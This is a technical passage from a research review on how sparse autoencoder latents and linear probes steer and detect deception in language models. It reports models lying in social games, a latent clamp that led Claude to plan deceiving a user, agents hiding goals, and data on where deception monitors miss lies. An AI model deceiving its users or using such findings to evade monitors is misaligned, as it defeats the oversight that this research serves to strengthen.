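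Other work also subtracts after encoding. *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the latents with the largest absolute difference between positive and negative samples. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) uses a similar method as a baseline for steering models that control robots. The baseline subtracts the average latent values in failed attempts from those in successful ones and converts the result back into a steering vector.

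Steering also depends on which latents are chosen. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) uses labelled datasets to help label latents, instead of descriptions written by a language model. Its SAEs steered far better than an earlier benchmark, AxBench, had reported, though still not quite as well as prompting. Some of the weak steering that Zhu and colleagues blamed on nonnegativity may therefore have come from picking the wrong latents. AbsTopK's gains in steering were also small.

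### Dictionaries trained on steering vectors

Another way to avoid unfamiliar inputs is to train the SAE on steering vectors. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) matched each token's activation from an unsafe response with the most similar activation from a safe one and took the difference, producing a large set of small steering vectors. Their SAE has 16 nonnegative latents, about four of them active at a time, and no offset. Every reconstruction is therefore a sum of nonnegative amounts of 16 directions, and zero means that the two activations are the same.

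Hiramatsu and colleagues steered Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with each direction and had a language model describe how the answers changed. Many directions introduced harmful topics such as hacking or explosives. Others made the models call a request illegal or leave out details, which is unexpected for components of an "unsafe" vector. In a signed dictionary, a refusal direction could have a negative coefficient because unsafe text contains less refusal than safe text. Here the coefficients can't be negative, so Hiramatsu and colleagues infer that the unsafe vector adds refusal.

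In this case the sign rule helps interpretation by removing an ambiguity, but the inference could still be wrong, because other latents may point away from refusal and outweigh the ones that point towards it. Removing the refusal component from the ordinary difference in means gives better evidence. At layer 13 of Qwen, compliance with harmful requests, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.018 without steering, 0.057 with the full unsafe vector, and 0.352 with the unsafe vector minus its refusal component. If the unsafe vector had pointed away from refusal, removing that component should have lowered compliance. The effect was much smaller at two other layers and absent at the fourth.

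A vector named after one pole can therefore include a component that steers the model towards the other. The average activation on deceptive text minus the average on honest text might similarly include a component that makes a model more candid, for instance if the deceptive examples often discuss the risk of being caught.

Hiramatsu and colleagues also tried singular value decomposition, a signed method closely related to PCA. The sign of each direction it finds is arbitrary, so they had to interpret every direction and its negative separately, turning 16 candidates into 32. Removing the refusal direction found this way raised compliance at layer 13 of Qwen to only 0.107. Like PCA, the method differs from an SAE in more than its signs, so the signs need not be the reason compliance stayed low.

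Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, also train on differences but allow negative latent values. Their encoder has no ReLU, and a limit on the sum of the values' absolute sizes keeps them sparse. In their example, a "pretty pink round matte frame" becomes an "ugly grey round metallic frame", so three concepts change and two stay the same. Signed values suit such pairs because the order of the texts is arbitrary, and swapping them should reverse each change. Hiramatsu and colleagues always subtract safe from unsafe, so they need a sign less.

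Joshi and colleagues prove that their method recovers the concepts that change, up to their order, scale and sign. The proof assumes, among other things, that no two concepts always change together. If honesty and deception were separate features but every pair of texts that gained one lost the other, the guarantee would not apply, and the method could merge them into one signed latent. Training on differences therefore has the same limitation as comparing two groups.

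### Zeroing, clamping and adding

Researchers who want a model to be more honest can set a deception latent to zero, clamp it to a negative value, or add an honesty direction. Clamping fixes a latent at a chosen value on every token. Where each edit moves an activation depends on whether honesty and deception share an axis.

In a two-dimensional example, the origin is the SAE's offset and the deception direction is d = (−1, 0). The honesty direction h is (1, 0), the opposite of d, if honesty and deception share one axis, and (0, 1) if honesty is a separate feature. Before steering, a deceptive text with a deception latent of 3 is at (−3, 0), and ordinary text is at (0, 0).

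| Edit | Deceptive text, one axis | Deceptive text, separate features | Ordinary text, one axis | Ordinary text, separate features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−3, 0) | (−3, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Set the deception latent to 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Clamp the deception latent to −2 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Add 5h | (2, 0) | (−3, 5) | (5, 0) | (0, 5) |

Setting the latent to zero removes deception but never adds honesty, and it has no effect on text where the latent was already off. Removing deception is enough to produce honesty if the offset lies at the honest pole, as in the earlier example where 98% of tokens were honest. If the offset lies in the middle, the edited text is neutral.

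If honesty and deception share one axis and the offset is neutral, clamping the deception latent to a negative value moves the deceptive text to the honest side, exactly where adding 5h moves it. If they are separate features, the negative clamp moves the text to a region that would mean less than no deception, which the model may never use. The clamp can also move the text to an unused region when the two share an axis but the offset is already at the honest pole, because it then overshoots that pole.

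Adding an honesty direction has the most variable result. If honesty and deception are separate features, the deceptive text ends up at (−3, 5), which keeps its deception and adds honesty. The model might then confess to the lie or tell it in a franker tone.

Adding the difference in means between honest and deceptive text combines two of these edits. If honesty and deception are separate features, the difference points along h − d = (1, 1). Adding three times that vector moves the deceptive text from (−3, 0) to (0, 3), which removes the deception and adds honesty. A signed vector can therefore outperform any single latent even when honesty and deception are unrelated features.

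### Honesty and secrecy in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues steered Claude 3 Sonnet by clamping latents and leaving the SAE's reconstruction error unchanged. They set each clamp as a multiple of the latent's maximum value in the SAE's training data. Clamping a latent for secrecy and discretion to five times its maximum made the model plan, in its written reasoning, to lie to the user and keep a secret.

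In their main case study, a user asked Claude to forget a word. Claude said that it had, although a transformer can't delete a word from the conversation. A latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the answer. Clamping this latent to twice its maximum activation made Claude reveal the word and explain that it could not forget it. Clamping a different latent, for openness and honesty, also produced an accurate answer.

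Both successful edits added a direction rather than subtracting deception. The experiment shows that an honesty direction can make this model more truthful on this prompt, but not that the direction is the reverse of a deception direction. Adding the dilemma latent also turned a false answer into a true one, even though a dilemma is not the opposite of a lie.

Two other experiments used negative clamps. In the first, clamping a latent for errors in code to three times its maximum made the model invent an error message for correct code. Clamping the same latent to minus five times its maximum made the model ignore a real bug and predict the output that the correct code would have given. In the second, clamping a latent associated with the assistant persona to minus two times its maximum led the model to say that it was a person.

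The encoder never gives these latents negative values, yet subtracting their directions had sensible effects. Training with nonnegative values therefore doesn't make the negative side of a direction useless for steering, but it is unclear whether that side has a meaning of its own. The code-error latent was active on the bug, so clamping it to −5 removes the error signal and also pushes far in the opposite direction. If setting it to zero had the same effect, removing the error signal would be enough to explain the result. For the assistant latent, "a person" could be the opposite of an AI assistant or just the self-description a text predictor produces when nothing marks it as an assistant.

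Signed vectors do not necessarily steer a model better than nonnegative latents. Templeton and colleagues compared latents with difference-in-means vectors, which they built from the few examples that had helped them find each latent. In seven cases where a latent steered the model successfully, the difference vector worked about as well in two and failed in five, including the one for secrecy. Differences between so few examples contain a lot of incidental detail, and they expect larger datasets to narrow or reverse the gap.

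### Suppressing and amplifying deception in Llama

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, steered Llama 3.3 70B using SAE latents for deception and role-play, including one labelled "Tactical deception and misdirection methods". They added the latents' directions at strengths from −0.6 to +0.6. They call the negative strengths suppression, but adding a negative multiple of a latent's direction also changes activations where the latent was already off, so the edit is closer to clamping the latent to a negative value than to setting it to zero.

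Berg and colleagues mainly studied when models claim to be conscious. They prompted the model to focus on its own focusing, then asked whether it was conscious at that moment. It answered yes in 96% of 50 trials when they suppressed two to four of the latents together, compared with 16% when they amplified the latents. Nobody knows the right answer, so the result can't show which setting made the model more honest.

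The results of the same edits on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, are more relevant. The model's truthfulness score was 0.44 with the latents suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified. It was higher with suppression in 28 of the 29 categories that allowed a comparison. Berg and colleagues suggest that the latents may belong to a "domain-general honesty axis". They also found little systematic effect on violent, sexual and other restricted content, which makes a general loosening of safety training a less likely explanation.

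The TruthfulQA result is good evidence that these directions affect whether the model gives true answers. It is weak evidence for a single honesty-deception axis, because it compares suppression with amplification and not with the unsteered model. If the unsteered model also scores about 0.44, then adding deception makes answers worse and subtracting it has no effect, as we would expect for a concept without an opposite. If the unsteered score lies well between the two, subtraction helps, but perhaps only by removing deception or role-play that was already active.

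TruthfulQA also measures accuracy more directly than honesty. A model playing a person who believes a myth will repeat the myth, which makes its answer inaccurate but not deceptive. Berg and colleagues pooled deception latents with role-play latents, so either kind could account for the drop in accuracy. Al Zami and colleagues' results suggest that the two kinds are at least partly different.

Comparing three edits to the same model on the same questions would test the axis more directly: setting the deception latents to zero, pushing them below zero, and adding an honesty latent. If pushing the deception latents below zero raises truthfulness no more than zeroing them does, their negative values probably have no separate meaning. If it raises truthfulness more, and changes the model's word probabilities in the same way as adding the honesty latent, a shared axis becomes much more plausible.

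## Detecting deception with probes and with dictionary latents

A deception monitor only has to score deceptive text higher than other text. Nonnegativity may therefore matter less for monitoring than for steering or for interpreting a dictionary, because a classifier's negative weights can restore the sign that an SAE removes.

### How a classifier restores the sign

Suppose that honest text lies at +2 on an axis, ordinary text at 0 and deceptive text at −3, and that the SAE's offset is at 0. A nonnegative dictionary covers the axis with an honesty latent and a deception latent. A classifier that gives the deception latent a weight of +1 and the honesty latent a weight of −1 recovers every position on the axis, with the direction reversed:

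| Text | Position | Honesty latent | Deception latent | Score from both latents | Score from the honesty latent alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | +2 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deceptive | −3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Real classifiers also use a latent for one concept as evidence against its opposite. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 113 classification datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, including one that asks whether a historical figure is male. The single latent that best predicted the answer was labeled "references to female individuals", so the classifier only had to count it as evidence that the figure was not male.

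The same reasoning covers a whole dictionary. If e is the SAE's reconstruction error, then x = Dz + b + e, and the score of a probe w on the raw activation is

w · x = Σ zᵢ (w · Dᵢ) + w · b + w · e

Every linear probe on raw activations is a signed weighting of nonnegative latents, plus a constant and an error term, because each weight w · Dᵢ can be positive or negative. When the error term is small, a classifier that uses all the latents can therefore detect anything a linear probe can, even though the latents are nonnegative.

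The classifier still has to learn the two weights separately. If its training examples are all deceptive or ordinary, the honesty latent is always zero and its weight is never updated. With a signed latent, the weight learned from deceptive text would also apply to honest text. This helps if the latent's two sides are real opposites but causes mistakes if they are unrelated, and Wieciech and colleagues' judges usually found the two sides unrelated.

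### When the classifier can't recover it

When the dictionary has no deception latent (last column of the table), deceptive and ordinary text get the same score, whatever weight the classifier uses. A benchmark with only honest and deceptive text would not reveal the problem, because every deceptive example still scores above every honest one, giving a perfect AUROC of 1. In deployment, where most text is ordinary, the monitor would be useless. A missing honesty latent would do no harm in this example, because the deception latent alone separates deceptive text from everything else.

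In the equation, the missing pole becomes part of the error term, which a probe on the latents never receives.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured how much of a deception probe's margin on Qwen3-8B falls in the SAE's reconstruction error. The probe separates correct code from code that passes the visible tests by hardcoding their answers. Its average margin was 3.84 on raw activations. The SAE's reconstruction kept 1.00 of that, or 26%, and the other 74% was in the error. Removing the 50 latents that best reproduced the probe's score changed 32.7% of its predictions on the reconstruction but only 2.1% on the raw activations.

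A missing pole could cause an error this large, but so could any other direction the dictionary doesn't cover. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that a linear function of the activation predicts a large fraction of SAE error, so the errors contain much structure that a dictionary could in principle have represented. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found less of this linear structure in the errors of SAEs trained on clinical text than in those of the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs, so narrower training data can recover some of the signal.

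If the dictionary is missing the deception pole, its error along the probe's direction should be large on deceptive examples and close to zero on honest ones. Tiwari and colleagues report only the average margin, which doesn't show whether the loss was one-sided.

### Searching for a latent named "deception"

A classifier trained on dictionary latents can use any latent, whatever its label, and can give it a negative weight. Searching the labels for "deception" and monitoring only the matching latents allows neither, so this method depends entirely on a suitable latent having that label.

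*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tests whether dictionary latents detect deception, using a game in which a player can win by lying about its secret role. All 38 models tested lied at least once. Gemma Scope latents labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive during most of the lies. Only a latent for secrecy in interactions was reliably active.

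DeLeeuw and colleagues also tried to stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying by turning labelled latents up and down, again without success. One of these, "tactical deception and misdirection methods", was also among the latents Berg and colleagues used to change the same model's accuracy on TruthfulQA. Adjusting a latent can thus affect a model's answers to trivia questions without controlling whether it lies strategically. DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and some models played only twice.

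The same paper reports better results without labels. On 149 prompts about insider trading, the latents' overall pattern separated refusals from responses in which the model made the trade. However, the most informative latents concerned securities regulation, trade execution and quantities in structured data, so they may have detected trading rather than deception.

Latents for secrecy were also the most influential in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (Lim, Leow and Chia, 2026). A transcoder is similar to an SAE but learns to reproduce a layer's output from its input. Lim and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B a secret word, told it to keep the word hidden, then asked for it. They traced 112 "deception" latents from prompt words such as "hidden" and "confidential", and the top two by influence were labeled "secrets/confidentiality" and "Obscuring information".

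Turning down the ten most frequent features made the model reveal the word in every case where it had withheld it. But turning them up also made it reveal the word in half of those cases, so the features don't behave like one end of an honesty axis. Withholding a word on instruction is also a weak example of deception.

Single latents sometimes detect deception. *Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) reports two SAE latents that detected deception well in a social game about finding impostors, although steering with them did not make the model lie less. When a latent labeled "deception" fails to detect it, the label may be wrong, the latent may be specific to another context, or training may never have produced a latent for deception. The nonnegativity constraint contributes only to the last of these problems.

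### Raw activations against latents on Liars' Bench

Moustafa and colleagues made the most direct comparison on deception data. They trained seven kinds of probe for Gemma 2 27B, once on the raw layer 31 activations and once on the 131,072 latents of a Gemma Scope SAE at that layer. The training data were 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a collection of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations.

They tested the probes on four parts of Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that open-weight models produced. In the convincing game, the model must persuade a user of something false about itself, such as that it is human. In gender secret, a fine-tuned model knows the user's gender but denies knowing it. The two harm-pressure sets place the model in a dangerous context, such as helping to build a bioweapon. In one set it picks a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, and in the other it denies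 knowing how to do something hazardous.

The table gives AUROCs for a logistic probe and for an upper bound. To compute the upper bound, Moustafa and colleagues asked the model whether its last response was deceptive, then trained a probe on half of each test set's activations and tested it on the other half.

| Test set | Logistic, raw | Logistic, latents | Upper bound, raw | Upper bound, latents |
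|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Gender secret | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Harm pressure, multiple choice | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Harm pressure, denied knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

Across all seven probes and four test sets, using latents lowered AUROC in 17 of 28 comparisons, raised it in six and left it unchanged in five. Moustafa and colleagues describe harm pressure as an exception where latents helped some probes, but the only AUROC gains there were two of 0.01, both on the multiple-choice set. One quadratic probe also caught more lies about denied knowledge at its default threshold, with recall rising from 0.20 to 0.36. Its AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.48, so the higher recall came from the position of the threshold rather than better separation of lies from honest answers.

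The upper bounds in the table show that the SAE preserves nearly all the linearly readable difference between lies and honest answers, at least at the follow-up question. Detection fails to transfer from DolusChat to other kinds of lie, but it also fails to transfer when raw activations are used.

The transferred probes perform worse than chance on denied knowledge because they have learned the wrong sign. In Mistral Small 3.1 24B, a logistic probe on raw activations had an AUROC of 0.13 or 0.14 on this set, depending on the layer, so reversing its score would have made it a good detector. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that lying under safety pressure has the opposite representation to ordinary fabrication. A simpler possibility is that denying hazardous knowledge resembles a refusal, and the probe associates refusals with honest behaviour. In either case, a classifier that can use negative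 weights can still learn the wrong weights.

Probe performance varied with the type of lie in the training data. Moustafa and colleagues compared logistic probes trained on DolusChat fabrications, omissions, exaggerations, all three, or no DolusChat data. At the deeper of two layers, training on fabrications worked best for the convincing game, omissions for both harm-pressure sets, and no DolusChat data for gender secret. Training on all three types was never best. The researchers didn't test these differences for statistical significance, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

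### Earlier comparisons on other concepts

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE probes help a practitioner who already has good alternatives. For each dataset, they chose the method with the best validation score, first from five ordinary kinds of probe on raw activations and then from those five plus SAE probes. On Gemma 2 9B, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets when SAE probes were included, and average test performance was slightly lower than without them. SAE probes also gave no overall advantage when training data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled.

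They often generalized worse as well. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French. The latent wasn't active on the French phrase at all. "Living room" has no opposite, so the sign rule can't explain this failure.

At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised with jailbreaks that the probes had not seen in training. Linear probes on raw activations were almost perfect. A probe on a single SAE latent couldn't fit the training data, and probes on about 20 latents fit it but did distinctly worse than the raw-activation probes on the new jailbreaks. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data closed about half of this gap.

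Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction rather than on only a few latents. It still did significantly worse on new jailbreaks than the probe trained on raw activations, so the SAE had discarded useful information. Partly because of these results, the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

Tillman and Mossing (2025) had more success at OpenAI, in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*. They used a version of GPT-4o and an SAE with about 512,000 latents to detect harassment, violence, incorrect answers and the sentiment of film reviews. Their SAE probes used each latent's highest value over all tokens in a passage. These probes generally beat a raw probe on the last token, except on sentiment with little training data. They generalized worse than the raw probe in two of four tests on a new language or text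 format.

The advantage may come from pooling over tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes with the same pooling beat a last-token probe on 19.6% of 60 datasets, and on 2.2% without it. When they gave the raw activations a better way to combine tokens, the pooled SAE probes won on only 8.7%.

Tillman and Mossing also came closest to testing the sign rule. They trained probes on the SAE's pre-activations, which can be negative, and found no substantial difference from probes on the latents. But they again took each latent's highest value over the passage, so the probe received a negative value only if the pre-activation was negative on every token. If a long answer contained a brief lie, the probe would not receive a negative value for an honesty latent. On sentiment, a probe that used the last token's pre-activations without pooling was competitive with the raw probe. But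 pre-activations also include small positive values that the SAE sets to zero, so this result can't isolate the effect of the sign.

### Deception probes since 2025

Most of the progress on detecting deception has come from probes on raw activations. In 2025, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested a method in which researchers ask the model "Was your last response deceptive?", fill in the answer "No" and use a probe to classify the activations on that answer. According to Moustafa and colleagues, Apollo reported almost perfect separation of deceptive responses from ordinary ones. Moustafa and colleagues trained their own version of the probe on DolusChat, and it had AUROCs between 0.43 and 0.58 on Liars' Bench with raw activations from Gemma.

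von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, examined eight earlier linear probes. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, half from the default assistant and half from the model playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Many of the probes failed to flag the characters' false statements, especially when both true and false answers followed the same character prompt.

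Three further datasets cover cases in which the true answer is the less likely one, contradicts the character's private belief, or breaks a formatting instruction. Every earlier probe failed on at least one of them. A new linear probe passed all three after training on simple facts that included answers in conflict with instructions. All nine probes are linear classifiers with signed weights, so the improvement came mostly from better training data.

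*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) scaled up this approach with 163,016 labelled transcripts. The labels mark statements the model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive. The largest probe is a small transformer that takes activations from six layers and many tokens. On SHADE-Arena, where an agent pursues a hidden task alongside its official one, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor given only the agent's actions.

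Another test used two models that both deny having a particular hidden goal, which only one of them has. The probe flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials, although the transcripts have the same structure.

For agents, Hollinsworth and colleagues add a question about misbehaviour to each transcript, prefill two different answers, and subtract the probe's score for one from its score for the other. This gives each transcript its own baseline, so there is no need to choose in advance which text counts as zero for all transcripts, as a fixed SAE offset requires.

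A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many deceptive runs when few false positives are allowed. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports had an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. The probe used activations from GLM-4.7-Flash as that model processed transcripts written by Gemini, so it detected signs of deception in the text, not the internal state of the model that deceived.

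### Latents a probe uses and latents that drive the answer

A signed weighting of latents shows which ones a probe depends on, but not whether the model does too. Tiwari and colleagues distinguished the two kinds of dependence in Gemma 2 9B, using the general truth direction from *Truth is Universal* as the probe. They instructed the model to answer incorrectly when judging whether statements were true or false.

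One ranking of the SAE's 16,384 latents uses the size of w · Dᵢ, which measures how closely a latent's direction Dᵢ matches the probe's direction w. A second ranking uses the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False" with respect to each latent's value. Only 12 latents appeared in the top 100 of both rankings, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

They then removed groups of 16 latents from the activation by subtracting each latent's contribution, and counted how often the model's answer changed:

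| Latents removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by both direction and activity | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Removing the probe's direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the direction affects behaviour. But the latents that match it most closely account for only about a third of that effect. Removing a latent that points the same way as the probe changes little if the latent is rarely active, which is why also selecting latents by activity helped so much.

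The edits did not make the model honest. In one run on 800 statements, removing the latents that ranked high on both lists changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and four from "False" to "True", while accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Those latents pushed the model towards "True", so removing them weakened that push whether or not the statement was true. The size of w · Dᵢ also ignores its sign, so latents that count for and against truth can end up in the same group. When Tiwari and colleagues removed more than about 96 shared latents, the later removals partly reversed the effect of the earlier ones.

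A monitor can work well with latents that correlate with a behaviour without causing it, but that correlation may disappear in a new setting, as it did for the probes that tracked compliance instead of truth. The list of important latents can also depend on the training settings. When Tiwari and colleagues changed the regularization of an ordinary logistic probe, the overlap between its top 30 latents and the original list fell as low as 7%, although accuracy on the training data stayed at 98% or higher.

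### How much of the gap comes from nonnegativity

Nonnegativity probably explains little of the performance gap between classifiers trained on SAE latents and those trained on raw activations. On deception data, the gap is small when the classifier can use every latent. It is larger for harmful requests, but fine-tuning on chat data closed about half of it while keeping the latents nonnegative. SAE probes also do worse than raw-activation probes on many concepts that have no opposite, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page.

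The sparse-probing results suggest a different cause for the loss. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAEs with more active latents per token gave better probes, while the total number of latents hardly mattered. If splitting axes in two had left too little room for other concepts, wider dictionaries should have helped. A simpler explanation is that sparser codes discard more weak signals of either sign.

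The remaining possibility is that the dictionary is missing the deception pole, which would leave part of the signal in the reconstruction error. This could explain some of the loss in Tiwari and colleagues' code probe and in Smith and colleagues' reconstruction probe. Neither experiment included a signed dictionary or can distinguish the effect of a missing pole from ordinary reconstruction error.

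### The missing comparison

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have compared signed and nonnegative dictionaries of equal width and sparsity on the same deception data. Zhu and colleagues' probing tasks for AbsTopK don't include deception. Reconstruction scores can't replace such a test, since *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the 113-dataset study, warns that they may be a poor guide to practical tasks.

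*Beyond SAEs* (2026) is a good template for studying deception. It compares dictionaries at three matched combinations of width and sparsity, trains each with several random seeds, and fits probes to the best one or five latents on the same 113 tasks. Researchers could train TopK and AbsTopK dictionaries on the same chat transcripts, using the same measures to prevent dead latents. A third dictionary, nonnegative and twice as wide, would show whether extra latents make up for the lack of negative activations.

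The test data should include ordinary text as well as honest and deceptive text, since a missing deception latent can otherwise go unnoticed. The researchers should report how many lies each monitor catches at a false alarm rate of 1% or lower. If nonnegativity only splits an axis into two latents, the signed dictionary should do better when the probe is limited to one latent and lose that advantage when the probe can use both. If nonnegativity removes the deceptive pole, the signed dictionary should keep its advantage even when the probe uses every latent, and the nonnegative dictionary's error should be largest on deceptive text.

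Another experiment would take less compute because it could use an existing JumpReLU SAE instead of a new dictionary. Researchers could keep each pre-activation whose absolute value exceeds the latent's threshold, along with its sign, and compare a probe on these values with one on the ordinary latents. Unlike Tillman and Mossing's experiment, this would restore large negative values while still removing small ones. The SAE never learned to use the restored values, so many of them would be interference, and a null result would be weak evidence. A clear improvement in detecting deception would be the first direct evidence that nonnegativity removes information a monitor needs.
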